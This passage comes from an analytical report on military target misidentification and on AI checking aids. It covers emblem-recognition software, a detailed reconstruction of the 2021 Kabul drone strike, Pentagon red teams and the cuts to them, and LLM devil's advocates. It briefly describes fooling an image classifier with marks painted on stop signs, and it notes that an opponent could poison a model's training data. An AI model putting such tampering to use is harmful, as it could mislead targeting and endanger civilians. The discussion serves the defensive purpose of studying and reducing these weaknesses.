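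Someone could also trick the software with paint. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which researchers added marks resembling wear to stop signs, and a classifier, which assigns a label to an image, labelled every one as a speed-limit sign. Other researchers found that detectors, which must also locate the sign in the scene, recognised the signs every time. According to Galliott and Scholz, the first test was unrealistic because its images had been cropped perfectly by hand. They found it hard to imagine a trick that worked at every angle, distance and light level, but called for more research. In 2026, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues still listed misreading altered stop signs among the weaknesses of such software.

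Even perfect recognition of protective emblems would prevent only some misidentifications. In most of the cases from Iraq and Syria described earlier, US forces mistook ordinary houses, cars and workshops, which do not carry emblems, for military targets.

### The Australian trials

In a footnote, Lewis and Ilachinski write that Australia's armed forces "have already conducted field experiments showing the utility of this function". They cite no document and give no figures.

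The experiments may have involved Athena AI, a system from an Australian company of the same name, although neither CNA nor the system's developers link the two. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes it as software that looks for protected symbols, non-combatants, and signs of surrender or injury. It alerts the operator when it identifies a person or object that forces are not allowed to attack.

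Work on the project began in 2018. A former military lawyer wrote scenarios that required difficult decisions based on limited intelligence, and the team used them to draft rules for the software. Workshops with lawyers, philosophers and specialists in human performance then produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. The display shows the software's confidence levels, and the developers want users to learn when to trust a label and when to check it against other information.

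Roberson and colleagues describe how the team designed the system but don't report how often it misses emblems or wrongly reports them. They mention plans for the government's Defence Science and Technology Group to test it independently. One of them, Stephen Bornstein, runs the company. A company sheet, Athena AI (2023), lists reviews by that group and by Deakin University but doesn't give the results. It also names the Australian Army's headquarters and combat engineers as customers.

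There is therefore good evidence that Australia has software for recognising emblems, but CNA's remark is the only evidence here that it proved useful in the field. In a later laboratory experiment by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, mock Athena-type labels did not significantly affect cadets' decisions to shoot, though the experiment did not test protected symbols.

### Pass-or-fail tests for emblem recognition

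In April 2026, Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* proposed making emblem recognition a condition for using targeting software. The Pentagon does not specifically require such software to recognise aid workers. The article argues that the training data consist largely of combat footage, in which emblems appear to be absent or treated as background.

Software trained this way could also mistake aid work for military activity. Aid groups travel in convoys, sometimes in armoured vehicles, store supplies in guarded compounds, use a lot of radio equipment and talk to armed groups to keep their staff safe. Many display their own logos instead of the emblems in the Geneva Conventions. Visible markings did not prevent the Israeli strike on a World Central Kitchen convoy in April 2024.

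Under the proposal, the Pentagon's test office would show the software scenes containing protected emblems, and the software would pass only if it did not recommend a strike. Before using a system, commanders would also have to certify that it could handle the aid groups and civilian conditions in their area. The International Committee of the Red Cross would help set standards for training data. Just Security prefers to start with existing emblems because current designs for a new one would be technically hard to adopt widely.

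A pass would be weak evidence of reliability unless the test was large. If software handles 300 independent scenes without a mistake, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its true failure rate is below about 1 per cent. That estimate holds only if the scenes resemble those the software will process in war, including dusty roofs and infrared video. Software that never recommended a strike would also pass, so testers would have to include lawful targets to measure false alarms.

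The test is for software that nominates targets, and it would not create a separate check on targets that people propose. But testers could use the same scenes to test a checking aid, which would pass if it flagged the emblems. This might be the easiest part of CNA's proposal to test before a war.

The article also recommends that Congress require the Pentagon to disclose when targeting algorithms are involved in civilian harm, even if the algorithms only supported a human decision. Investigations rarely record why a strike went wrong, and these disclosures could begin to provide that information if they described the software's output.

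### A pattern of life for civilians

Analysts studying a suspect's movements count visits to places linked to an armed group as evidence against the suspect. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that analysts have no matching process for visits to places that would suggest innocence, such as a clinic or an aid office. This omission biases the analysis towards finding a threat. A short period of observation adds to the problem because the video can miss a weekly market.

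The proposed remedy is to collect information about civilian life as deliberately as armed forces collect it about the enemy. Sensors could count people and vehicles at different hours, language software could search reports for references to schools or shelters, and residents could contribute to online maps. Other software would look for routines in the combined data. Simulations might then help planners anticipate how people would behave.

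This idea bears more directly on misperception than CNA's others, because it could provide an innocent explanation for behaviour that looks hostile. In the case of the men at the gate in Mosul, it might have shown that such traffic was normal for the street. It is also the hardest to build, because a civilian pattern of life needs months of data on places that nobody yet regards as targets, whereas the alerts need a few images of one site. Such a database would amount to mass surveillance of a population, and armed forces could also use it to find targets.

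CNA's 2023 paper described a data source that depends less on surveillance. USAID, then the US government's foreign aid agency, was leading work on a Human Security Information System in which aid groups and others would report the locations of clinics, water plants and similar sites. The system would store these reports in a blockchain, a shared record designed so that nobody can secretly alter past entries. A standard format would let armed forces load the data directly into their systems and update their no-strike lists.

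At the time, aid groups faced different procedures in each war, incompatible systems and slow processing. CNA cites the 2015 US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, as a failure that better information might help prevent. But a blockchain would not detect a location that was wrong when first entered. Most families also have no organisation to register their homes for them.

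### An automated pause

CNA recommends tactical patience for soldiers as well as software. In one case, a car kept approaching a checkpoint after a soldier had fired a warning flare. The soldier noticed the haze, decided there was time for another flare and fired it. The driver saw the second flare and stopped.

Lewis and Ilachinski suggest that software could encourage similar restraint by pausing an attack when it detects certain risk factors, such as the arrival of civilians, or when some requirement has not been met. The proposal is only a few lines long and does not specify how long the pause would last or who could end it.

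Those details determine whether the software is still a checking aid. A prompt to look again is just a flag that is harder to ignore, provided the strike cell can continue at once. If the software locks the weapon for a minute, it blocks the strike for that minute, even though people make the final decision.

The pause would need exceptions, because CNA accepts that troops under fire, or about to lose an important target, may need to act immediately. But an exception for self-defence could exempt many of the strikes that most need a second look. CNA's analysts found air strikes in Afghanistan that began in self-defence and continued after the danger had passed. Margulies adds that some US targeting units relied too heavily on claims of self-defence, which let them avoid the stricter procedures for planned strikes. One compromise would let the crew skip the pause before the first shot but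 require it before the next. Recording every use of the exception would also let reviewers see whether it had become routine.

### Foundation models and conflicting evidence

CNA's four alerts all depend on images or video, so none would have caught the weaknesses in the written files from Tabqa, such as the note that a supposed weapons factory had been a bakery.

CNA does not propose a fifth alert for conflicting evidence, but Lewis and Ilachinski mention software that could help with written evidence. They cite GAIA (Generating Alternative Interpretations for Analysis), a research system, as an example of combining several AI techniques. It extracts references to people, places and events from text, images and video in several languages and stores them in one database. An aid built on GAIA could place the bakery report beside the weapons-factory report and prompt the user to check which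 was right.

*Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023), a commentary by three analysts at the research organisation RAND, comes closer. It suggests using foundation models (large AI models trained on very broad data, such as those behind ChatGPT) to combine intelligence reports, journalism, information from aid groups and social media posts, and to pick out signs of danger to civilians. The models would also provide a "gut check" by comparing current decisions with historical data and flagging anomalies, possible oversights and bias.

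The commentary does not explain what the model would count as an anomaly. The model might look for similarities with past strikes that went wrong, but that would require reliable records of past errors, which are scarce. Alternatively, it might flag any target that differed from those in past strikes. This method could miss a family home labelled as a headquarters, because the home would resemble other headquarters in the records, and it would raise a false alarm for a real but unusual target.

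A check that compares the documents in one target folder with each other would not depend on past strikes. The strike cell could verify each flag by opening the documents. The check would miss a mistake repeated in every document.

Information from outside the folder could reveal such a mistake, but it may be incomplete or false. RAND warns that elderly, poor and rural people are less likely to be active online, so a model that relied on social media would have the least data on them. False posts could also cause errors, and an opponent could plant misleading data in the model's training set. An armed group might invent reports of families in a building to protect its fighters, so a flag based on such reports should show where they came from and whether anything else supports them.

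## The Kabul drone strike of August 2021

Lewis and Ilachinski applied their proposals to one real case, the American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021. They discussed it in less than a page and relied on early news reports. Official findings, part of an internal investigation and some of the drone video are now public, so one can estimate when each alert could have gone off and how much time the strike cell would have had to act on it.

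The cell believed it was attacking a car bomb. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer who worked for Nutrition and Education International, an aid organisation based in California. The Center for Civilians in Conflict names the nine people who died with him: three of his children (aged 10 to 20), a cousin, and five other children (aged two to seven).

### From the first stop to the courtyard

Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Islamic State's Afghan branch, had killed 13 US troops and at least 170 Afghans at Kabul airport during the US evacuation. General Kenneth McKenzie, whose command oversaw the operation, said in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021) that the cell and the commanders at the airport received more than 60 intelligence reports of imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike. Some of these agreed with what the drones showed and others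 conflicted with it. The reports repeatedly linked a white Toyota Corolla to the next attack. That narrowed the search very little, because the Corolla is the most common vehicle on Afghan roads, according to The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021).

The strike cell worked from Qatar, according to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*. Its best lead was a compound in Kabul that intelligence had linked to ISIS-K planners, and on the morning of 29 August up to six Reaper drones watched it. The timeline below follows McKenzie's account.

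| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:52 | A white Corolla stops at the compound. Two men get out, and a man there gives them a bag. |
| 09:05 | The car picks up another man carrying a bag. |
| 09:35 | It reaches the aid organisation's office, and all three men go inside. |
| 11:19 | The men unload bags and jugs from the boot and leave three minutes later. |
| 12:11 | The car stops at another office building, where it stays until 13:27. |
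| 14:00 | It returns to the aid office. Several men load the boot with what analysts take to be explosives. |
| 15:47 | It leaves with four men aboard. |
| 16:11–16:39 | Three passengers get out at different places. |
| 16:51 | The car backs into a walled courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. |
| 16:53 | A Hellfire missile hits it. |

Around the time the men unloaded the jugs, the cell learned of intelligence that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies somewhere in Kabul.

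The courtyard was the closest the car had come to the airport all day, and McKenzie said the cell feared the car could reach the boundary within moments. The cell's commander had the authority to order the strike. To limit harm to anyone nearby, the cell fired while the car was stationary and set the missile to explode inside it.

According to Khan (2023), in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*, one person told Central Command's internal investigators that new intelligence had indicated the airport attack would be delayed until the next day. The cell went ahead because it was afraid of losing track of the car.

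McKenzie said that the strike was not rushed, because the cell had followed the car for eight hours, but also that there had been no time to develop a pattern of life. Both statements can be true, because the cell spent the day comparing the car's movements with reports of threats and did not find out what the buildings on the route were. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* says that the cell apparently had no idea that one of them was an aid organisation's office.

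### The last two and a half minutes

*Newly declassified video shows US killing of 10 civilians in drone strike* (Savage, Schmitt and colleagues, 2022) describes about 25 minutes of footage from two drones, which the New York Times obtained through a lawsuit. About two and a half minutes before the explosion, a blurry short figure in white appears beside a taller one in black as the car backs in. A laser range finder appears briefly about 70 seconds before the explosion. Twenty-one seconds before the explosion, the picture from one drone shudders, which probably marks the launch.

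Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's Inspector General, reviewed the strike on the orders of the Secretary of Defense. He found that a child was visible about two minutes before the launch, which matches the short figure in the video. According to Just Security, he also told the New York Times that the footage showed six people, two of them children, nine seconds before the launch. The strike cell had reported two men, one in the car and one outside it.

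CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports the Inspector General's conclusion that nobody noticed the child in real time. He told reporters that the child was "100% not obvious" and that a viewer would have had to be looking for a child to notice one (Stars and Stripes, 2021). Within three hours of the strike, analysts who reviewed the footage frame by frame concluded that it had killed at least three children.

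The CIA was also watching by drone. In *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*, Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand report that the agency warned of civilians in the area, possibly including children in the car, but the missile was already in the air.

### What remains classified

The Inspector General's team interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 who had taken part directly in the strike. The public has only the Inspector General's answers at a press briefing and a one-page summary, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS [civilian casualties] in Afghanistan* (2021). Khan obtained 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's earlier investigation. The New York Times had asked for about eight hours of video, and it is not clear what happened to the rest of the footage.

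The intelligence that first pointed to the compound is also secret. The Inspector General said that other correlations, which are secret too, between Ahmadi's car and the one the cell was looking for made it reasonable to treat his car as a vehicle of interest. Outsiders cannot check this, so they may underestimate how strong the case looked at the time. But the secret material could also contain evidence of further mistakes. Adam Schiff, who then chaired the House Intelligence Committee and had received information about the strike, said the public findings did not address serious concerns.

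### How the strike cell read what it saw

The Inspector General attributed the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". He found no violation of law, and he thought the cell's conclusion was wrong but "not unreasonable" given what it knew. He said the evidence about the car could support the suspicion or be read as benign. The released documents and later reporting show this ambiguity in individual observations.

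| Observation | The military's reading | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla stops at the suspected compound | It is the car in the intelligence reports | Ahmadi was collecting a laptop from his employer's house |
| The men receive a black bag | Explosives, since the airport bomber had carried a black backpack | The laptop was in the bag |
| Several men load the boot "gingerly" | The containers hold explosives | Full water containers are heavy |
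| The car takes an "erratic route" | The driver is avoiding cameras, as ISIS-K instructs | He was running errands and driving colleagues |
| A man shuts the gate behind the car and somebody runs across the courtyard | The house is a staging point and the people belong to the plot | A family was greeting a relative |
| A large fireball follows the missile | The car held explosives | A propane tank behind the car caught fire |

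The last observation came too late to influence the decision, but it made the error harder to discover. That day, U.S. Central Command (2021) said it was confident it had hit the right target, citing secondary explosions. The investigators' experts disagreed about what had caused the flame.

The other mistakes depended on the one about the first stop. Savage and colleagues identify the building as the home of the aid organisation's director. In September 2021, McKenzie still described it as definitely associated with ISIS-K, because militants had fired rockets at the airport from that spot the day after the strike. According to Khan, the launch site was about 200 metres from the house, and the New York Times's reporters identified the car that launched the rockets as a white Toyota. The Inspector General confirmed that the cell had never tracked the Corolla it was seeking. The warning about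 a white Corolla may therefore have been correct. If so, the strike began with a misassociation, which was followed by a series of misperceptions.

McKenzie said that, over the day, "you begin to build probabilities". An invented calculation shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the cell starts with a 1 per cent chance that the car holds a bomb, then makes five observations and judges each to be three times as likely for a bomber as for an ordinary driver. If the observations are independent, they multiply the odds by 243 and raise the chance to 71 per cent. But if ordinary drivers in Kabul do all five things just as often as bombers, the chance should still be 1 per cent. In the real case the observations were not independent, because analysts interpreted the later ones in light of the first.

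By the same arithmetic, one more observation that is ten times as likely for an ordinary driver would reduce the 71 per cent to about 20 per cent. A long visit to an aid organisation might be such an observation, but only if somebody recognises the building and includes the visit in the calculation.

### Testing the alerts

Lewis and Ilachinski suggested that three of their ideas might have helped in Kabul: an alert for civilians entering the area, an automated pause and a civilian pattern of life. The table covers these and the other three alerts from their proposal. It gives the time left before the probable launch, not the explosion.

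| Check | What it needed | Earliest flag | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian pattern of life | The location of the aid office, compared with the car's stops | 09:35 | More than 7 hours |
| Civilians entering the area | Recognition of a child in blurred video from above | About 16:51 | About 2 minutes |
| Automated pause | A flag from another check | About 16:51 | About 2 minutes |
| Change since the damage estimate | Earlier images of the courtyard | About 16:51, if such images existed | About 2 minutes |
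| Swapped vehicle | A change of car during the tracking | None | None |
| Protected symbol | A visible emblem | Probably none | None |

The swapped-vehicle alert is the aid CNA designed for misassociation, but it would have found nothing because the drones followed the same car from 08:52 until the strike. The software would have reported a match all day, which might even have strengthened the cell's confidence. An aid would have needed a description of the ISIS-K car more specific than "white Corolla", or a more exact location for the compound, to detect the real error. If the original intelligence contained either, that detail is still classified.

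Symbol recognition would have helped little, because Ahmadi drove an ordinary car to a family house. The cell could hardly have had a detailed damage estimate for a courtyard that the car entered two minutes before the strike, so checking for changes since the estimate would not have helped much either. Older images of the house would have been useful, however, because four related families lived there, and a few days of archived drone footage, if any existed, might have shown children in the yard.

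The alert for civilians is harder to judge. A detector would have had the same poor pictures as the cell. Airwars quotes the investigation's finding that trees and a courtyard overhang limited the view. The camera with the better angle into the yard recorded in black and white at low resolution, while the sharper colour camera showed little of the people inside. Both filmed from above, which makes it difficult to estimate height, the most obvious sign of a child. Some of the victims were in rooms beside the courtyard, where no camera could have seen them.

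Software could have counted people, which is easier than recognising children, and warned that there were more than the two men the cell had reported. But the cell had already taken one man in the courtyard for a conspirator, and it might have taken the others for conspirators too. The count would also have included children walking in the street outside, and the cell had already decided that the walls would shield pedestrians there.

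Even a correct warning about a child would have addressed only part of the error. The cell could have waited for the child to move and then killed Ahmadi. That might have saved most of the victims, which is a good reason to want such an alert, but the target would still have been an aid worker. The alert could have prevented the misidentification only if somebody had asked why children were running up to a supposed car bomb.

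The effect of an automated pause depends on its length and timing. A one-minute pause triggered by the first glimpse of the short figure would have ended more than a minute before the crew fired, so it would have changed nothing unless somebody had used it to search the picture for children. A pause that began nine seconds before the launch, when two children were visible, would have delayed the missile. But this was a self-defence strike, and an exception for self-defence would probably have let the crew skip the pause.

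### The stop at the aid office

The civilian pattern of life is the strongest part of CNA's case. Drones followed the car for eight hours, and for more than three and a half of those it was at the aid organisation's office, from 09:35 to 11:22 and again from 14:00 to 15:47. Lewis and Ilachinski noted that the US military had no process for weighing innocent stops, so the cell had no regular way to count those hours in Ahmadi's favour.

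Knowing that the building was a charity's office would also have made the most damaging observation, that the men loaded supposed explosives there, look much less suspicious. In Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Drone Killed 10 Afghans, Including Aid Worker & 7 Kids*, the reporter Matthieu Aikins describes video of Ahmadi loading canisters of water at the office.

A program could do this check without advanced AI by comparing each stop of a tracked car with a map of civilian sites. A no-strike list alone would not be enough, even if it included the office, because it warns people only when they are about to attack a listed building. In Kabul, the car had stopped at the office earlier and was struck elsewhere.

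The weak point was the data on protected sites. The aid organisation was registered with USAID, so one part of the US government knew it existed. It is not public whether the registration gave the address of the Kabul office. Just Security argues that after 20 years in the city, the military either lacked a full record of such places or had failed to put the record into its no-strike system. Without the address, even the best software would not have flagged the office, and the cell would have learned nothing from the lack of a flag.

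With the address, the flag would have appeared 43 minutes after the car did. The cell could have asked officials who worked with aid groups about the organisation and its staff. It could also have sent some of its drones to look for other white Corollas.

A visit to a charity does not prove innocence, since an attacker might work there or deliver goods there. In a city full of clinics, schools and mosques, many drivers stop near one, so a program that flagged every such stop would produce many false alarms. A stay of almost two hours, with everybody going inside, is more informative than a brief halt in the same street. Nobody has published figures on how often attackers and ordinary drivers make such visits, so how much more informative it is remains unknown, and the factor of ten in the calculation above is only an illustration.

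### Whether a flag would have changed the decision

Choosing the right alert is easy after the fact. In Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, the Inspector General acknowledges that he had weeks to review data that the cell had to digest in hours. On the day of the strike, a flag about an aid office would have arrived among dozens of reports of imminent attacks, some about unrelated threats.

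The cell was also expecting a bomb. Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies the US drone programme, told The Intercept that everyone was "primed to look for another car bomb" and that a short deadline encourages mental shortcuts. If the interviewee's account is right, the cell fired despite a report that the attack would not come until the next day. That report weakened the case for striking at once, though it did not show that the car was harmless. Since the fear of losing the car outweighed the report, it might well have outweighed a blurred figure flagged in the last two minutes.

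The morning flag would have had a better chance of being heeded. At 09:35 the cell had spent less than an hour on the car, the men had not yet loaded the containers, and the cell could have checked the address without letting the car go. It also had a military reason to take the flag seriously. McKenzie said that limited resources had kept the cell from tracking anyone else as closely, so following Ahmadi took hours that it could have spent on the people who fired rockets the next day.

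Still, the cell could have explained the visit away by deciding that ISIS-K was using the charity as cover. The reviewers of the 2015 Mosul strike similarly explained the absence of visible weapons by saying that fighters hid them. CNA's claim that AI could possibly have averted the deaths is therefore reasonable, but it depends mainly on the aid-office check and on an address that the cell did not have.

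### The Inspector General's recommendations

The Inspector General made three recommendations for hurried strikes and strikes in cities:

- Strike cells should adopt procedures that reduce the risk of confirmation bias.
- They should share information more widely during a mission, both inside the cell and with supporting units elsewhere.
- The military should review how cells check for civilians before a strike.

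With better information sharing, the cell might have received the CIA's warning sooner, though perhaps by only a few seconds. CBS News reports that, to counter confirmation bias, he wanted a "red team" to challenge the intelligence.

The Secretary of Defense approved the recommendations in December 2021 and punished nobody, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *No U.S. troops behind a drone strike that killed Afghan civilians* (2021). Zenko objected that reviewers had made the same recommendations after earlier strikes without dealing with the faulty intelligence behind those strikes. The Inspector General's narrow wording implied that the problems were confined to hurried strikes, which Just Security doubted.

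None of the three recommendations mentions software, but a Central Command spokesman told the New York Times that the military needed a stronger way to scrutinise intelligence analysis in real time, which could mean a person, a program or both. Either would have needed information on who occupied the building in Kabul where the car spent nearly half the day.

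## Red teams and civilian-harm staff as human checkers

A year after the Kabul strike, the Pentagon assigned people to question target identifications. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, issued in August 2022, set out 11 objectives and 133 actions, with a deadline of September 2025. One objective was to reduce misidentification, partly by countering confirmation bias.

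### What the plan required

*Tracking Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan (CHMR-AP)* (Hunke, Shiel and Voss, 2024) lists ten actions under that objective. Voss, the intelligence officer whose account of target development appears above, had helped draft the action plan. Regional commands had to write procedures for red teams, groups that test the assumptions behind a plan. The commands also had to train staff about bias before deployment and publish a policy on positive identification, including how certain staff should be of a target's location and function. Other actions were to standardise the terms used to express certainty, review the training of imagery analysts and open a red-team school.

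A separate objective covered the information any check would need. Commands were to set up civilian environment teams, which study the people, services and infrastructure in an area. Intelligence databases were to include the locations of humanitarian organisations, the kind of record the Kabul strike cell lacked. The plan also called for the Pentagon's research office to report on technologies that could reduce civilian harm, including machine learning.

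In July 2023 the Pentagon also changed its law of war manual. The 2016 edition said that the law does not presume people to be civilians. The new text directs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. A red team could therefore ask a strike cell for its evidence without first proving that a target was civilian.

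### What a red team does

The plan defines a red team as trained staff who independently explore alternatives from the perspective of adversaries, the civilian environment and others. The team can act as a devil's advocate, arguing against a position whether or not its members believe the argument. Its work is sometimes a set step in targeting but continues throughout the process. The definition gives the team no veto, so its objections are advice, like the flags from a checking aid.

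In the warehouse example, a red-team member might ask what else the crates could hold, or whether two reports of rockets came from the same informant. The most useful question might be what the analysts would expect to see if the building stored only flour. If they would expect to see much the same thing, the member could ask for another week of surveillance before the folder went to the commander.

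Officials told the Daily Herald that civilian-harm staff had joined attack planning and some strike teams in the Middle East and Africa. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a republished ProPublica story, adds that some staff acted as a red team and pushed back on strikes. These descriptions are too general to show how often an objection changed a decision.

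The Joint Staff later put a weaker definition in its intelligence manual. As the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) quotes it, a red team is "an ad hoc organizational element" that considers the perspective of "adversaries and others". The quoted text does not mention trained members or the civilian environment. A team that follows this definition could spend its time on how the enemy might respond to a strike without checking whether the target is an enemy.

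### How far the Pentagon got

The Army closed its red-team school in 2021 for lack of money, then reopened it with $5 million. The first course after reopening lasted about six weeks, from August to October 2023. According to Hunke and colleagues, Central Command, European Command and Africa Command hired red-team staff. The school focused on cognitive bias, but it was unclear how much of the teaching concerned civilian harm. Joint Special Operations Command wrote its own training on bias and made it part of mission rehearsals.

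The Department of Defense Inspector General rated the misidentification objective "partially complete" as of February 2025, meaning that 10 to 50 per cent of its actions were complete or mostly complete. By July 2025 the rating was "at risk" because one or more of the responsible organisations had stopped work.

The Joint Staff had added standard terms for certainty across its manuals but had not set the level of confidence that intelligence must reach for positive identification. The Inspector General thought this might fall short of the plan's intent. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had asked only for standard terminology, which is a fair reading of the text. But without a set level, a red team that thinks a target is only 55 per cent likely to be military has no common threshold to cite.

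Nobody set out to measure whether any of this reduced misidentification. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended performance goals and measures for the plan in *Civilian Harm* (2024). The Pentagon rejected the recommendation. Claims about the value of the staff therefore rest on the judgement of people who worked with them.

### The cuts of 2025

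In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army's leadership each proposed to shrink or abolish the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained commands and collected lessons from past strikes. The Spokesman-Review reported that employees of the Pentagon's separate civilian-harm policy office then learned that both their office and the Center would close. Congress had required the Center by law, and in May the Pentagon asked it to repeal the requirement. The Army folded what remained into other policy offices. In *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025), one official called this streamlining and another called it "strategic sidelining".

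The best figures for the Center come from Turse (2026), *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed the figures for his own command at a Senate hearing, according to the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*.

| Staff | Before | After | Reported by |
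|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time | Defense One |
| Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 | Turse |
| Central Command's team | 10 | 1 | Office of Senator Mark Kelly |
| Central Command's team | 16 | 1 | Defense One |

The two starting figures for Central Command may differ because one counts posts and the other counts people. Some reports put the Center's original staff at about 30, perhaps because they leave out contractors. The Department of War's *Strengthening U.S. Military Operations*, the Center's report for fiscal year 2024, mentions many contractors.

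The Army also stopped paying red-team instructors. The Joint Staff told the Department of Defense Inspector General that it was exploring replacement training with the University at Albany. The Army also ended work on a database of civilian harm, which was meant to hold reports and lessons in a standard form. Designers of checking aids would need such records, but testers had so far found the database unusable.

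### The AI assistant

The Center was developing an AI assistant while it was losing staff. Turse learned of the assistant from an unreleased Pentagon report, probably the Center's annual report to Congress for October 2024 to September 2025, which the Department of War (2026) has put on its website.

Turse describes the assistant as a way to speed up assessments, which in the Pentagon's civilian-harm policy are reviews of whether a strike harmed civilians. By this description, the assistant is used after a strike and does not check proposed targets, so it replaces none of the red team's work before a strike.

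Faster assessments could still indirectly help aids that warn of misidentification, if they recorded why each strike went wrong. But the Army had stopped funding the database for such records. Officials also told Turse that the remaining staff were not allowed to investigate major incidents, such as the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

### Reasons for the cuts and objections to them

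*Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth considered the focus on civilians "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". The Army's acting secretary called the programme redundant. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the Inspector General that the Center still had full-time staff, as the law requires, and that policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities.

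Cooper gave the most substantial defence, telling senators that protecting civilians had moved from "compliance to culture", that dozens if not hundreds of people took part, and that the nine people removed from his team had kept working in other roles. A strike cell where everyone looks for civilians would certainly be better than one that leaves the job to a single specialist. But the members of the Kabul cell also wanted to avoid killing civilians, and they still mistook water containers for explosives. The plan made red teams independent because people who share a mistaken belief are unlikely to notice the mistake.

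Hegseth had polled his commanders in early 2025, offering three options: cut 65 per cent of the staff, keep a small central office, or close the programme. Nine chose the first, which preserved the most. The heads of the nuclear and cyber commands rejected all three and asked to keep the full programme. In a memo, Central Command warned that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". The warning carries some weight because it came from people who order strikes and had little obvious reason to favour a programme that slowed them down, but it is a prediction made in a budget dispute, and no error rates support it.

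Former staff disagree about what the programme could have achieved. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, March 2026) reported that current and former officials thought the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. Later, current and former staff told ProPublica that it was impossible to know whether a stronger team would have prevented the casualties in Yemen and Iran. The second view fits the evidence better because the Pentagon never measured the programme's effect. Wes Bryant, the Center's former chief of harm assessments, called the Inspector General's evaluation a "whitewash" that played down the damage (The Intercept, 2026).

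In April 2026 Colby proposed partially restoring the civilian protection program with 70 full-time staff. Regional commands could rebuild their teams, and the Center would move from the Army to the Joint Staff. The commanders supported the idea, but at the end of August *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel, 2026) still described it as under consideration. In his memo, Colby justified the 70 posts by the need to investigate harm, report to Congress and pay victims. All of that work follows a strike, so the restored staff would not necessarily include people who challenge targets.

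### Whether organised dissent reduces bias

Intelligence agencies have long taught analysis of competing hypotheses, a method that the CIA analyst Richards Heuer devised. The analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks in each cell whether the evidence is consistent with the explanation. The analyst then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

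In Kabul, the columns might have been "car bomber" and "ordinary driver", and the table would have shown how little of the evidence distinguished between them. But the method covers only explanations that somebody has thought of, and it doesn't show who is in a building.

In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work with or without the analysis of competing hypotheses. The task had known probabilities, so the researchers could score the answers. Analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

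*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes a similar comparison. Analysts used a list of clues to estimate which of four tribes a person belonged to, a task similar to deciding whether a driver is a bomber. Those using the method were better at judging which clues were useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate. Simple arithmetic helped much more. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, then combined several analysts' answers, which reduced the average error by 61 per cent. A strike cell could do the same if its members wrote down their estimates before discussing them, although combining estimates cannot remove an error that everybody shares.

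*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), by Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, reports an earlier experiment that helps explain why the method disappoints. Participants mostly agreed on which hypothesis a piece of evidence supported, but they disagreed about its importance and gave more weight to evidence that favoured their own view. The method reduced this bias only among participants without experience in intelligence analysis. An experienced analyst can list the consistent and inconsistent evidence in a table and still decide that the inconsistent items hardly matter.

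Red teams add a person to the method, and it seems to matter whether that person really disagrees. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, tested 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members initially preferred the same option, while others included a real dissenter. Some groups also used a devil's advocate procedure. Real disagreement did more than the procedure to keep groups from seeking mainly information that supported their preference. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, found that a sincere minority stimulated better thinking than people assigned to play devil's advocate.

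None of these participants was directing an attack, and an officer trained for months may argue better than a volunteer given a role for an hour. The results still suggest choosing red-team members who start with different information, such as someone from a civilian environment team who knows that a building belongs to a charity and so has a reason to object. Someone told to object to whatever the cell believes may only give its members practice in defending that belief.

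### Language models as devil's advocates

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, can produce objections at almost no cost. In a randomised experiment, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested four versions of an LLM devil's advocate on groups that made decisions with a recommendation from another AI system. The devil's advocate challenged either that recommendation or the majority's opinion, and it either took part in the conversation or did not respond to the group.

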